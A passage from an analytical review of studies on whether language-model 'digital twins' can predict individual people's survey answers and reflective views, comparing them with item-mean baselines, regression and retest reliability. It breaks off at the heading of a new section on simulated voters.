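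Peng and colleagues also point out that the full twins were closer to the demographic versions, at 0.132, than to the empty persona or the real people. This is weaker evidence because the full record includes the same 14 demographic facts, so we would expect some resemblance even if the model used them properly.

*Representation bias* means that the twins were more accurate for some people than for others. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict each twin's accuracy from its human counterpart's demographics. Accuracy tended to be higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The bias could come from the model's default, if the training text mostly reflects the views of educated people. The result for moderates has a simpler possible explanation, because a forecast near the middle of the scale is never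 very far from a moderate answer. In the job study, differences in performance by sex, race and age were slight.

*Ideological bias* is the distortion that points most directly to the model's own stance. In the job study, twins cared more than people did about an employer's environmental record (3.45 against 2.88 out of 5) and about its leaders' openness (4.43 against 3.83). They also objected less to algorithms. When a job posting said an algorithm would screen applicants, people's confidence that the firm would find the best candidates fell by 0.33 points on a seven-point scale, while the twins' fell by about 0.04. These errors moved the average for the whole sample, whereas a stereotype would exaggerate the differences between groups.

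Peng and colleagues describe the twins' views as both "pro-human" and "pro-technology", but not all the results fit neatly. For example, twins were more willing than people to pay taxes for other people's healthcare, but also more likely to say that people should take care of themselves. The evidence that twins favour AI over humans is also weak. They rated human ideas for health apps 0.07 points lower on a five-point scale after learning that the ideas came from either humans or AI. When they were told outright that the ideas were human, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant.

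In the most striking example of *hyper-rationality*, people picked the right definition of charges such as a "resort fee" or a "concession recovery fee" 52% of the time, while twins did so 99.9% of the time. The model used its own knowledge in place of the person's, even though it was told to allow for human limits.

The twins' knowledge could be an advantage in predicting a reflective view, since Railton's A+ would certainly know what a resort fee is, but it did not give them each person's reaction to the fees. The study included a small test of this. Participants saw the correct definition of each fee before they rated its fairness, so they had the same fact as the twins. The average ratings were almost identical, at 3.28 for people and 3.27 for twins, but partly because errors cancelled out. The twins rated ticket delivery fees a full point too fair and toll transponder charges nearly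 a point too unfair, and their ratings varied only half as much as people's.

Two other studies suggest that the label "hyper-rationality" also covers a different kind of error. People often stick with whatever option they start with, as a famous experiment on organ donation found. When the researchers reused that experiment's wording, they found no clear effect among people in this sample but a strong one among the twins. When donation was the default, 88% of twins stayed registered, compared with 61% of people. A less familiar version about green electricity had a large effect on people and no clear effect on twins.

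The same thing happened with misinformation. Earlier research had found that prompting people to think about accuracy makes them more selective about the political news they share. The new study tried this with entertaining headlines, such as one about a stolen gold toilet. The prompts had no reliable effect on people, but the twins became more selective, as the earlier research would predict. In these cases the model seems to have reproduced published findings about people in general, rather than drawing on a demographic stereotype or its own stance.

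### Which answers the twins predicted better

The twins were better at ranking people on questions about personality, social life, reasoning and technology than on political questions. They also did worse where one answer was more socially acceptable, and where people had to judge something as good or bad. The political result rests on only 12 outcomes. Still, these weaknesses are a problem for predicting reflective views, which often concern politics and nearly always involve judging something as good or bad.

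It is also hard to predict when the twins will fail, even for people who can predict fairly well how humans react. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly academics, managers and students, to predict the results of five of the experiments. They gave each person the average answer in the control group and asked for the average in the treatment group, for both humans and twins. The actual effect fell within the 95% confidence interval of the group's predictions in all five experiments for humans, but in only two for twins.

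### Whether better twins would have done better

A defender of digital twins could blame how these were built. The researchers put the data in a prompt instead of training a model on it, and they used GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025.

Peng and colleagues tried several alternatives, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 that they fine-tuned on the 500-question data. None did significantly better, and neither did Centaur, a model other researchers had trained on 10 million choices from psychology experiments. Reducing the randomness in GPT-4.1's answers gave the best results, raising the correlation to 0.232.

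These tests don't rule out improvement. The fine-tuning used none of the 19 studies, and it made the model worse at following formatting instructions. More recent models may also do better, but in the interview study, replacing GPT-4o with the far more capable Claude Opus 5.5 raised the twins' accuracy by less than four points.

A better defence is that the records, which included personality scores and reasoning tests, may contain little information about questions such as whether someone minds a resort fee. To check, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning system for each outcome, much like the classifiers in the interview study. Even with the full records and answers of 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as this system did after training on about 180 people, so GPT-4.1 made respectable use of what the records contained.

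Part of the remaining gap may be unpredictable. The researchers did not ask participants to repeat the new studies, so nobody knows how well their first answers would have predicted their second. The next case, a reanalysis of these data, examines how much participants differed from one another in stable ways.

The defence excuses the model's errors but does little to help anyone who wants to use such a model. If a twin's answer is one standard deviation above the twins' average, a correlation of about 0.2 justifies forecasting that the person's answer will be only about 0.2 standard deviations above the human average. The twins' average was typically off by 0.35 standard deviations, so on questions this far from the record, the model's error about people in general was larger than the adjustment that a typical person's own answers could justify.

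## Separating the person from the average answer

Whether better twins could have told people apart in the mega-study depends on how much of the difference between people is stable. Part of any answer reflects a passing mood or a careless click, which no forecaster can predict. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured that part using the 500-question dataset, in which people answered some questions twice, and also reanalysed the mega-study and two other public datasets. They conclude that most of what the twins miss is stable, and that much of the accuracy researchers report comes from predicting how people answer on average. They call a model that does this an item-mean surrogate.

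### The parts of an answer

Their method divides an answer into four parts. The first is the item mean. The second is the person's general tendency, since some people give higher ratings than others to almost everything. The third is the person's stance on this particular question, beyond what their general tendency would suggest. The rest is noise, which changes from one occasion to the next. In this invented example, three people rate their support for three proposals from 0 to 100:

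| Person | Proposal | Item mean | General tendency | Stance on this question | Noise | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Car-free centre | 55 | +10 | +15 | −5 | 75 |
| Ruth | New bus lane | 40 | +10 | −5 | +5 | 50 |
| Ruth | Sharing hospital records | 70 | +10 | −10 | 0 | 70 |
| Omar | Car-free centre | 55 | 0 | −20 | +5 | 40 |
| Omar | New bus lane | 40 | 0 | +10 | −5 | 45 |
| Omar | Sharing hospital records | 70 | 0 | +10 | +5 | 85 |
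| Mei | Car-free centre | 55 | −10 | +5 | 0 | 50 |
| Mei | New bus lane | 40 | −10 | −5 | 0 | 25 |
| Mei | Sharing hospital records | 70 | −10 | 0 | −5 | 55 |

A forecaster who knew only the item means would predict 55, 40 and 70 for everyone. Knowing each person's general tendency would improve the forecasts for Ruth and Mei but not Omar's, because he is average overall but dislikes the car-free centre much more than most people.

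A researcher needs a second set of answers to separate stance from noise. If Ruth's noise on the car-free centre were +5 the next time, she would answer 85 instead of 75, and both answers would be far above the mean of 55. To measure the stable share of the variance, the researcher subtracts the question's mean for that session from each answer, then correlates the first set of departures with the second. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, this correlation equals the stable share.

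Participants answered 49 questions twice, a median of about four weeks apart, and the correlation between their first and second answers was 0.612. Ahn and colleagues used a statistical model to divide this correlation between general tendency and stance. They also calculated how much of each part one could recover from the person's earlier answers, and how much from a twin. The twin was GPT-4.1-mini given the person's survey record, which did not include their answers to these questions.

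| Part of the departure from the item mean | Share of variance | Recovered from earlier answers | Recovered by the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Stance on the question | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

A forecaster could exceed the 58%, because the earlier answers also contain noise. One who knew each person's stable views would recover all of the first two rows.

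People differ from one another mainly in their views on particular questions, and very little in how highly they rate things overall. Short descriptions of a person mostly convey general characteristics, so they are poorly suited to capturing these differences.

The twin's success also depended heavily on the kind of question. On the ten of 49 questions about how far participants supported a policy, it recovered question-specific differences accounting for 13.4 percentage points of the variance. It recovered 1.5 points on the ten questions about what share of the public supports each policy, and 0.4 on the remaining 29, which came mostly from experiments on judgement. People's stances on those 29 were almost as stable as their policy views (49.7% of the variance against 55.7%), so there was still much for the twin to recover.

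People's views on policy tend to correlate with each other and with their party, which probably explains the difference. Older GPT-3 predictions for the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running political survey, fit this explanation. They accounted for 21% of the variance in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 0.05% in patriotism. However, the mega-study's twins did relatively badly on its 12 political outcomes, so political answers are not always easier to predict.

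### Tests for person-specific signal

The economic games in the interview study show how easily a score can mislead. When Park and colleagues correlated each participant's five choices with the five simulated ones, simulations built from demographic facts scored 0.56 and the combined twins scored 0.45. When the correlation was taken across participants within each game, the combined twins did better, scoring 0.11 against 0.04 for demographic facts. As with Ruth and her twin earlier, a forecast can score well on the first measure mostly by getting the average choice in each game right.

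Few researchers have checked for this problem. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that support using language models in place of human participants. Thirty-five tested only averages or other group-level results, 11 compared distributions of answers, and six predicted each participant's answers to several questions. None of the six compared its model's predictions with the average answer to each question.

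To run that comparison, a researcher can divide the participants into five groups, predict each person's answers from the other four groups' average answer to each question (the item mean), and score these predictions the same way as the twin's. On the 500-question data, the item mean reached 92.6% of participants' retest accuracy, while the twin reached 89.0%. A twin can therefore look close to human consistency while doing worse than a forecast that uses no information about that person.

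A second test removes the averages altogether by subtracting each question's human mean from both the real answers and the predictions. It then correlates the two sets of departures over every pair of person and question. The square of that correlation is the share of the variance in people's departures that the predictions account for. For GPT-4.1 with the full record, it was 4.44% in the mega-study. Subtracting the model's own averages from its predictions instead, which removes its errors about people in general, raised the share only to 5.70%.

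The 4.44% fell to 2.19% when the same model had only demographic facts, and to 0.10% with an empty persona. Demographic facts alone also recovered 3.11 points of question-specific variance, compared with 4.31 for the full record. Much of the model's apparent knowledge of a person's individual views may therefore be knowledge of how groups differ.

Relevant facts seem to matter more than a long record for predicting a person's answers. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, predicted answers to personality questions from several sets of facts about each person. A small set of facts closely related to the trait worked nearly as well as all the facts available.

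Shuffling the predictions tests whether even a small signal is real. Researchers pair each participant's answers with the predictions made for someone else in the same study, then recalculate the explained variance. This leaves the model's averages and the spread of its predictions unchanged and breaks only the link between prediction and person. Ahn and colleagues did this 10,000 times, and the explained variance never exceeded 0.036%, compared with 4.44% for the original pairing. So the twins contained a little information about the particular people they represented.

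The last test estimates how much the records could have revealed. Ridge regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of many facts, with a penalty for large weights so that it is less likely to fit chance patterns. For each question, the regression is fitted to four fifths of the participants, using their records to predict how far they depart from the item mean. It then predicts the remaining fifth, and the process repeats until everyone has a prediction. This explained 9.00% of the variance in the mega-study and 15.35% in the 500-question data, where the twin explained 5.28%.

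The regression had an advantage, because it used other people's answers to the same question to learn which facts in a record were relevant. Its results still show that the records contained information the twins did not use. But 15.35% is a quarter of the 61.2% that is stable. Unless a linear method misses a great deal, most of people's stable views on these questions are not in the records.

The mega-study did not collect a second round of answers from its participants, so the stable share of their answers is an assumption. If that share matches the one in the 500-question data, GPT-4.1 recovered 9% of the question-specific part. If the retest correlation were only 0.4, the figure would be about 16%.

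In Peng and colleagues' tests, the newer models explained less of the variance than GPT-4.1 did (2.19% for GPT-5 and 2.81% for Gemini 3 Pro). Zhang and Ma tested several other recent models on the 500-question data. Correlations across people on a single question were mostly below 0.30 and were no better than chance for about half of the tasks.

Despite these results, some twins do more than reproduce the average answer to each question. Park and colleagues' combined twins beat the most common answer by more than 13 points, on questions much closer to what people had discussed.

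### Why a twin can lose to the plain average

A twin that contains real information about people can still predict them less accurately than the item mean does. Let r be the correlation between people's departures from the item mean and the twin's predicted departures, and let s now stand for the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of real answers. If the twin has the right average, its squared error, as a multiple of the item mean's squared error, is

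1 − 2rs + s²

The 1 is the error from predicting the average for everyone. Varying the predictions reduces this error by 2rs to the extent that they vary in the right direction, but adds s² regardless of direction. This is the same as the earlier formula for carrying over a known departure, with s in place of b.

In the mega-study, r was about 0.2 and s was typically 0.63. The formula gives 1 − 0.252 + 0.397, or about 1.145, so the twin's squared error is roughly 14.5% larger than the item mean's. The twin helps only when s is less than 2r, which here means a spread below 0.4. The twins' averages were also typically off by 0.35 standard deviations, which adds another 0.12 to the 1.145.

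The item mean performed best in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined. The fourth, SocSci210, collects 210 social science experiments. Its predictions come from a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 of the experiments. Ahn and colleagues tested the model on the other 40.

| Dataset | Twin's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Variance in departures explained | Spread of predictions relative to people's |
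|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% | 0.63 |
| 500 questions | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% | 0.58 |
| ANES | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% | 0.99 |
| SocSci210, new experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% | 0.49 |

These accuracy scores mostly use absolute rather than squared errors, so the formula explains the pattern but doesn't reproduce the numbers. It is most useful for the ANES row, where GPT-3 explained more of the variance than the twins did anywhere else, with a correlation of about 0.33, and its answers varied almost exactly as much as people's. That spread suits a survey researcher who wants a realistic population, but it is far too wide for predicting individuals, because the formula would allow at most 0.66 times the spread of people's answers.

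Shrinking the predictions toward the human average fixes the problem but improves accuracy only slightly. When r is 0.2, the best amount of shrinkage leaves a relative error of 1 − r², or 0.96, which is 4% better than predicting the average for everyone. The correction also requires the human average and an estimate of r, and researchers get both by asking people the question.

Nobody has people's average answers after long reflection, so an item-mean surrogate, which predicts the average answer to each question, could be useful there if its averages were accurate. In the mega-study, the model's average answers correlated with people's at 0.77 across questions and differed from them by 8.6 points out of 100, but the study covered only ordinary questions.

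### Two results on fine-tuning

The studies appear to disagree about fine-tuning. Park and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B from 69.0% to 75.2% by training it on participants' data. But Ahn and colleagues found that two models recovered less of people's question-specific views after fine-tuning than before. The amount recovered fell from 4.31 points to 1.71 in the mega-study and from 5.67 to 0.52 in the 500-question data.

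The models differ mainly in their training data. Park and colleagues' model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions it was tested on, so it had the same advantage as the ridge regression. The mega-study's model trained on answers to the earlier questionnaires and was then tested on new questions about matters such as hotel fees. Toubia and colleagues did not report which participants their model trained on, so the 500-question result is harder to interpret.

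In SocSci210, a model fine-tuned to reproduce people's answers explained 7.57% of the variance in departures from the average answer on the experiments it had trained on, but only 0.73% on the 40 new ones. GPT-4o-mini, with no such training, explained 1.50% on the first set and 1.77% on the second. A second version of the fine-tuned model, trained on pairs of better and worse answers, explained 3.65% on the first set and 1.83% on the second, where it did about as well as GPT-4o-mini.

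The studies also used different scores. Park and colleagues counted exact matches, so we can't tell from their score how much of the gain from training came from better averages and how much from better use of the record.

In the economic games, averages do seem to explain the gain. Fine-tuning lowered the error to 0.24, compared with 0.29 for the combined twins, but the fine-tuned model did this by predicting the same choice for nearly everyone.

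Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on variety in the mega-study's model. The spread of its answers rose from 63% of people's to 93%, while its correlation with individuals fell to about 0.15. By the formula, that combination gives a squared error almost 60% larger than the item mean's, even if the model's averages are right. The typical error in those averages also rose, from 8.6 points to 20.3. Formatting probably caused some of that increase, because a version restricted to a fixed output format was off by only 9.5 points. But that version explained just 1.85% of the variance, so formatting doesn't account for the loss of individual detail.

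Zhang and Ma also found that realistic variety and individual accuracy can conflict. When they adjusted their twins' personality answers to match the distribution of people's answers, the twins' answers to each question correlated less with those of the individuals they represented.

There is good evidence that fine-tuning helps when other people have already answered the question, but little evidence that it helps otherwise. To use Park and colleagues' method for a reflective view, someone would first have to collect the considered opinions of several hundred people.

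### Personality answers with and without someone's posts

A twin's record may add little because it lacks the relevant facts or because the model uses them poorly. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues tested both possibilities in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026). They gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people, averaging about 870 words per person, and had the models complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. They then repeated the questionnaire without the posts to measure each model's default answers.

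The posts often made no difference. When the models answered one item at a time, Gemma's average error on openness was 0.49 points on a five-point scale with the posts and 0.47 without them. GPT-4's error fell from 0.58 to 0.50 with the posts. The largest improvements came where the model's default guesses were very poor. For example, when Llama answered the whole questionnaire at once, the posts reduced its error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68.

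All of these openness scores beat the study's main population baseline, which had an error of 0.68. But that baseline was easy to beat, because it was a random draw from the distribution of scores in an earlier survey. In the formula, a random draw has an r of 0 and an s of 1, so its squared error is twice that of always guessing the mean.

GPT-4's error on openness was larger for people whose real scores were lower. It was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of the sample, 0.4 for the middle half, and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The typical person in this sample was very open, with a median score of 4.25 out of 5, so a model that rated everybody as fairly open would show the same pattern. Its average error would seem acceptable, even though it would be badly wrong about the people whose scores were furthest from that default rating.

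Di Cursi and colleagues then gave the models each person's five trait scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 used the scores well for extraversion and neuroticism but less consistently for the other three traits. The three smaller models often gave answers closer to the middle than the scores justified. Part of the problem, at least for these models, is that they fail to use relevant information even when it is in the prompt. All four models are old, and a current one might do better.

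### When the default predicts people well

A model's default answer can also be a good prediction. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), about 2,900 Americans read pairs of invented life stories and chose which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story covered a whole life, including work, family, income and age at death. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made the same choices, told only that the person was an adult American. The human results were unpublished at the time, so the model could not have learned them in training.

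| Predictor of a person's choice | Correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person's choice four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |

GPT-5.4 predicted people better than another person did, although it had almost no information about them. Another person brings their own unusual tastes and noise, which the majority choice doesn't have. A forecast can beat retest agreement for the same reason.

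Abdel Haq and colleagues used the correlations to estimate how much each factor contributed. In their model, people respond at random about 30% of the time. After removing that noise, they estimate that on average 80% of people prefer one life in a pair and 20% prefer the other. They also estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned first, though the margins of error include 100%.

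Under the same assumptions, a predictor that always named the majority's preference would agree with people about 71% of the time. One given each person's true preference would agree 85% of the time, with the remaining errors due to noise. GPT-5.4's default comes close to 71%, and only information about the individual could raise it to 85%.

Such information barely helped when Abdel Haq and colleagues supplied it. They told GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added answers to eight questions about attitudes, such as how important a long life or financial comfort was to them. When the model answered directly, its correlation with people's choices rose from 0.326 to 0.330 with the demographic details, and to 0.356 with the attitudes added. When it used reasoning, the correlation went from 0.356 to 0.360, then fell to 0.331. The descriptions changed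 the model's choices more than rerunning it would, but didn't reliably bring them closer to the respondent's. The researchers therefore say they can't establish that the model reveals the preferences of specific individuals.

A default like this is informative but not specific to the person. If a model told someone which life they would prefer, it would usually be right, and the person might reasonably think it understood them. But it would be wrong in most cases where someone prefers the less common option, and giving it a short description of the person would do little to correct this.

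GPT-5.4's default answers also differed from the majority's, giving more weight to a long life relative to income than people did. The difference was 44% when it answered directly, which could be due to chance, and a statistically significant 126% when it reasoned first. Reasoning made the model better at predicting which life people would choose but moved it further from the trade-off they made between lifespan and income. People might also put more weight on a long life if they thought about it for longer. Respondents spent a median of about two minutes on each pair, so the study can't show whether the model was predicting what they would conclude on reflection or expressing its own preference.

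## Reactions to advertisements the interview never mentioned

The interview study and the mega-study differ in too many ways to show what counterfactual distance does on its own. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating its effect. The researchers interviewed homeowners about replacing windows and doors, then showed them a window company's advertising, which the interviews had not mentioned. Participants also explained their reactions, so when a digital twin was wrong, the researchers could ask whether the interview lacked what the person had relied on or the twin had reasoned differently.

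### Mailers, commercials and claims

An AI interviewer questioned 139 participants and asked follow-up questions. Another 154 recorded spoken answers to fixed questions. Both formats covered how people felt about replacing windows, how they chose what to buy, and what they thought of the company. People said more to the AI interviewer, at 952 words per person compared with 609, and those interviews covered more of the planned themes.

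Everyone then saw two mailers and two 30-second commercials and rated each from 1 to 5 on five statements, including one about whether it grabbed their attention. They also ranked two sets of three claims about windows. The twins, built with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, received the same images and videos. One version had only demographic facts and answers to screening questions, while the other also had the interview and the person's answers to questions about traits such as price consciousness.

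| Information about the person | Accuracy of ratings | Pairs of claims in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts (fixed-question group) | 72.6% | 63% |
| Demographic facts, traits and fixed-question interview | 74.2% | 67% |
| Demographic facts (AI-interview group) | 73.1% | 66% |
| Demographic facts, traits and AI interview | 74.3% | 67% |

Accuracy here measures closeness, as in the mega-study, so even the best twins were off by about one point on the five-point scale. Guessing would put half of the pairs of claims in the right order. The gains were statistically significant in the fixed-question group but not in the AI-interview group, though the two groups' gains did not differ reliably. The longer conversations gave the researchers more ideas about what customers want but did not make the twins measurably more accurate.

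The interviews did help the twins' ratings reflect differences between people. The rank correlation between people's ratings and their twins' rose from about 0.03 with demographic facts to 0.20 with the full record, in both groups. But these figures cover only 12 of the 20 rating questions. Deng and colleagues dropped the other eight because everyone gave the same rating in at least one set of answers, or in a random resample of one, which leaves the correlation undefined. People rarely agree that completely, so the identical ratings probably came from the twins. The researchers also didn't compare the twins with the average human rating for each question, so we don't know whether either the full or the demographic twins predicted people's ratings better than that average.

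### Missing facts and different reasons

One 72-year-old participant ranked a claim about reducing drafts first because the benefit would be immediate, and cared little whether a window would last another 30 years. The twin ranked durability first, explaining that "at this stage in my life, I want things that last". The twin already had the participant's age but drew the opposite conclusion from it, so a longer interview might not have prevented this mistake.

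To separate the two kinds of error, Deng and colleagues had an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, give each reaction in the AI-interview group two ratings from 0 to 4. *Training data relevance* is how far the person's own explanation traces back to what they said in the interview. *Reasoning fidelity* is how closely the twin's explanation matches the person's. The researchers used both ratings to predict the twin's accuracy, allowing for differences between the advertisements.

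The accuracy of ratings was 2.9 percentage points higher with each extra point of relevance and 8.5 percentage points higher with each extra point of fidelity. For the claims, the share of pairs the twin ordered correctly was about 6 percentage points higher with each extra point of relevance and about 17 higher with each extra point of fidelity. All four associations were statistically significant.

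Differences in reasoning therefore look like the larger problem, but low fidelity may be a result of the wrong answer as much as a cause. The twin gives its answer and its explanation together. If it ranks the wrong claim first, it will give reasons for that claim, and the judge will find that its reasoning differs from the person's.

The relevance rating is less circular, but it is not as independent as the study's main text suggests. The judge saw both explanations and gave both ratings in response to a single prompt, according to the appendix, although the main text says the twin's output played no role in the relevance rating. The two ratings correlate at 0.50 to 0.61. When the researchers replaced fidelity with a different measure of reasoning, the relevance effect for claims more than doubled. The study provides better evidence that both kinds of error exist than it does for any estimate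 of their relative size.

The judge's scores could also be wrong. In one published example, the person explained only that quality of work is important when buying windows. The twin's explanation was about drafts and comfort, but the judge still gave it 3 out of 4 for matching the person's reasoning.

### People reacted while twins deliberated

In a separate test, the same judge rated how deliberate each explanation was, from 0 for a gut reaction to 4 for systematic analysis. This time it rated the explanations one at a time, with no label showing whether a person or a twin had written each one.

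| Material | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2.50 | 2.74 |
| Mailers | 1.31 | 2.18 |
| Commercials | 1.60 | 2.23 |

Reactions to the look or sound of an advertisement made up 15% of the points in people's explanations but under 3% of those in the twins' explanations, which drew more on personal background. This difference appeared even though the twins' prompt included instructions to rely on shortcuts and avoid being overly rational. Part of the gap may come from the format, since people spoke their explanations and the twins wrote theirs.

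There is little evidence that this deliberate style caused the twins' errors. A larger difference in style predicted lower accuracy only for the claims, where people and twins were most alike. It barely predicted accuracy for the mailers and commercials, where the difference was largest.

Nobody asked these homeowners to think for longer and rate the advertisements again, so we don't know whether deliberation helps a twin predict their reflective views. The twin's explanation shows how a model deliberates when given facts about a person, but the person may weigh the same facts differently, as in the 72-year-old's case.

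### What one similar answer adds

Deng and colleagues then gave the twin information closer to what it had to predict. Before it predicted a person's reaction to one commercial, they gave it that person's ratings of the other commercial and their explanation. They did the same for the mailers and the sets of claims.

Adding one closely related response raised the accuracy of ratings from 74.3% to 78.7%. That gain was more than three times the 1.2 points that the interview and trait questions together had added to demographic facts in the same group. The share of claim pairs in the right order rose only from 67% to 69%, which could be chance.

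The difference between the two tasks suggests that the extra response may have taught the twins more about how people use a rating scale than about their views. Someone who rates one commercial generously will probably rate the next one generously too, and a twin can copy that without learning what the person likes. This is the general tendency described earlier as one part of an answer. It cannot help a twin predict a ranking, because every participant has to put one claim first and one last. The researchers offer a similar explanation.

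Finally, the researchers added to each twin's prompt the person's own explanation of the reaction the twin had to predict. Accuracy rose to 81.5% for ratings and 81% for pairs of claims, but the twins' ratings were still off by about three quarters of a point.

### Which facts help with which questions

A detailed account of someone's life may not help predict their answers to unrelated questions. When Zhang and Ma predicted answers to a personality questionnaire, accuracy was 76.4% from demographic facts alone, 75.3% from people's memories of the Covid pandemic alone, and 76.5% from both.

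In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) compared how well demographic facts and a person's earlier opinions help models predict that person's later opinions. Nine small open models predicted the latest votes of 5,775 members of Debate.org, a website where people argued over propositions ranging from the existence of God to the value of bishops in chess. The researchers gave the models each member's demographic facts, earlier votes, both or neither, and removed earlier propositions that closely resembled the one to be predicted. On a score that gives equal weight to "agree" and "disagree", the models averaged 50.5 with neither, 56.0 with demographic facts, 56.5 with earlier votes and 57.8 with both.

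These averages combine subjects with different results. In politics and religion, demographic facts improved predictions and earlier votes added little beyond them. Earlier votes were more useful in sports and entertainment, where demographic facts barely helped. Malone and colleagues conclude that political and religious beliefs are more closely tied to social identity. That is plausible, but their demographic facts included each member's political and religious ideology, and knowing that someone calls themselves an atheist is not very different from knowing how they voted on whether God exists.

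*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) tests an automatic way to find the relevant facts. An AI system read purchase questions from the 500-question dataset, suggested traits that might matter, and searched people's other answers for evidence of them. It kept two traits based on seven survey answers, reluctance to spend and a taste for distinctive brands, and wrote instructions for applying them. For new people and new products, replacing the whole survey record with this short description raised accuracy from 57.3% to 62.3% against people's first answers, and from 55.8% to 62.6% against their second. People's first and second answers matched 85% of the time.

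A follow-up test raises doubts about how much of this gain came from predicting individuals better, which weakens the apparent support for choosing relevant facts over supplying everything. The researchers trained a decision tree, a simple set of branching rules, on the same seven answers and some features of each product. It was right 65.8% of the time and made exactly the same predictions after they shuffled the answers among people, so it had beaten the twins using only the product features. A second tree, which used scores for the two traits, was 3.3 points more accurate when it had the right person's data. The researchers did not report a shuffled test for the twins themselves, whose written instructions may have improved predictions about shoppers in general.

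Deng, Ye and Candogan also applied the method to experiments on biased judgement, where none of the nine traits it proposed produced a detectable improvement over an empty persona.

### A large record and a random set of questions

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got much better results with data collected for other purposes. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, using 38 demographic facts and up to 728 other answers for each person. The twins then answered 183 further questions from the survey. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.59, about three times the mega-study's.

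One model, Qwen 3, was about 65% accurate with an empty persona, 70.6% with demographic facts and 76.2% with the full record. The extra answers in the full record helped most where the default was often wrong. They added 8.6 points over demographic facts on the hardest third of the questions and 2.2 on the easiest.

Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the panel's questions reveal more about individuals than those in the 500-question dataset. Another possible explanation is how they chose the test questions. They removed near-duplicates and then set aside a fifth of the remaining questions at random, so the record probably contained questions closely related to most of the 183 test questions. Only about 4% of the test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. Far more asked about migration, housing, work or income, where one fact can nearly determine another. In the interview study,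 too, gains were far larger for facts and behaviour than for attitudes.

### Questions nobody has answered

An older study, Kim and Lee's *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023), shows that the accuracy of predicted answers depends heavily on whether anyone has already answered the question. Kim and Lee trained a system on the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2021, using a small language model to represent each question's wording. They tested it on filling in answers that individuals had skipped, predicting answers for a year when the survey had omitted a question, and predicting answers to a question it had never seen.

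The measure was how often the system gave a higher probability of agreement to someone who agreed than to someone who did not. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

| Task | Correct ordering | Predicted average within 5 points of the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped answers | 86.8% | 91.9% |
| Question omitted that year | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Question never seen | 70.1% | 17.5% |

Even when the nearest available data was at least eight years away, predicted averages correlated with the real ones at 0.96 or more. Removing the 50 questions most closely correlated with the target also reduced performance only slightly. In both checks, though, the training data included answers to the target question from other years. Without any such answers, performance fell sharply, even though related questions remained in the training data. The fine-tuning results in the previous section showed the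 same pattern.

The language models in this study are now very old, and the largest of the three did best on unseen questions, so the 70.1% doesn't show what current models can do. The contrast between the three tasks is still useful because one system performed them all on the same survey. Predicting a person's reflective view resembles the task in the bottom row, because in both cases no sample of people has answered the question.

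### Separate points instead of a curve

None of these studies measures how accuracy falls as counterfactual distance grows. Setting four of them side by side gives something that looks like a curve:

| Study | Record | Questions | Accuracy from demographic facts | Accuracy from the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Life interview and survey answers | Survey on similar subjects | 60.4% | 72.8% |
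| Kinzinger and Hartmann, Qwen 3 | Household survey | Other questions from the same survey | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, AI interviews | Interview about windows, and traits | Advertising for windows | 73.1% | 74.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | Personality, reasoning and money | 19 new studies | 74.6% | 74.8% |

The benefit of the full record shrinks from 12.4 points to 0.2 as the questions get further from what the record covers. But the first study counted only exact matches, while the others gave partial credit for near misses, at least on questions with ordered answers, and partial credit tends to make gains look smaller. The studies also used different models, and their "demographic facts" ranged from five items to 38. The questions changed too, from facts and settled opinions to passing reactions. Participants rated each window advertisement only once, so some of the apparent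 effect of distance may be noise that no record could predict.

Within single studies, the results most like a curve measure something else. Kinzinger and Hartmann show that accuracy rises with the number of answers in the record, but a larger record is also more likely to contain an answer to a question much like the target. Kim and Lee found slightly better predictions for questions whose wording was closer to that of other questions. The relevance ratings in the window study come closest to measuring the right thing, but the judge needed the person's explanation to produce them, so a forecaster could not use them to decide beforehand whether to trust a twin.

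A usable measure would have to rely only on the record and the question. Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, offer a possible starting point. Using votes from Debate.org, they trained a language model to represent beliefs as points in space, with two beliefs close together when the same people tended to hold both. They then used each person's location in that space to predict their stances in new debates. When asked which of two beliefs went with a third, the model was right about 95% of the time on its training examples but only 67% on new ones. The distances also depend on which beliefs members of one website hold together now, and reflection could change those connections.

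## Simulated voters whose life stories a model wrote

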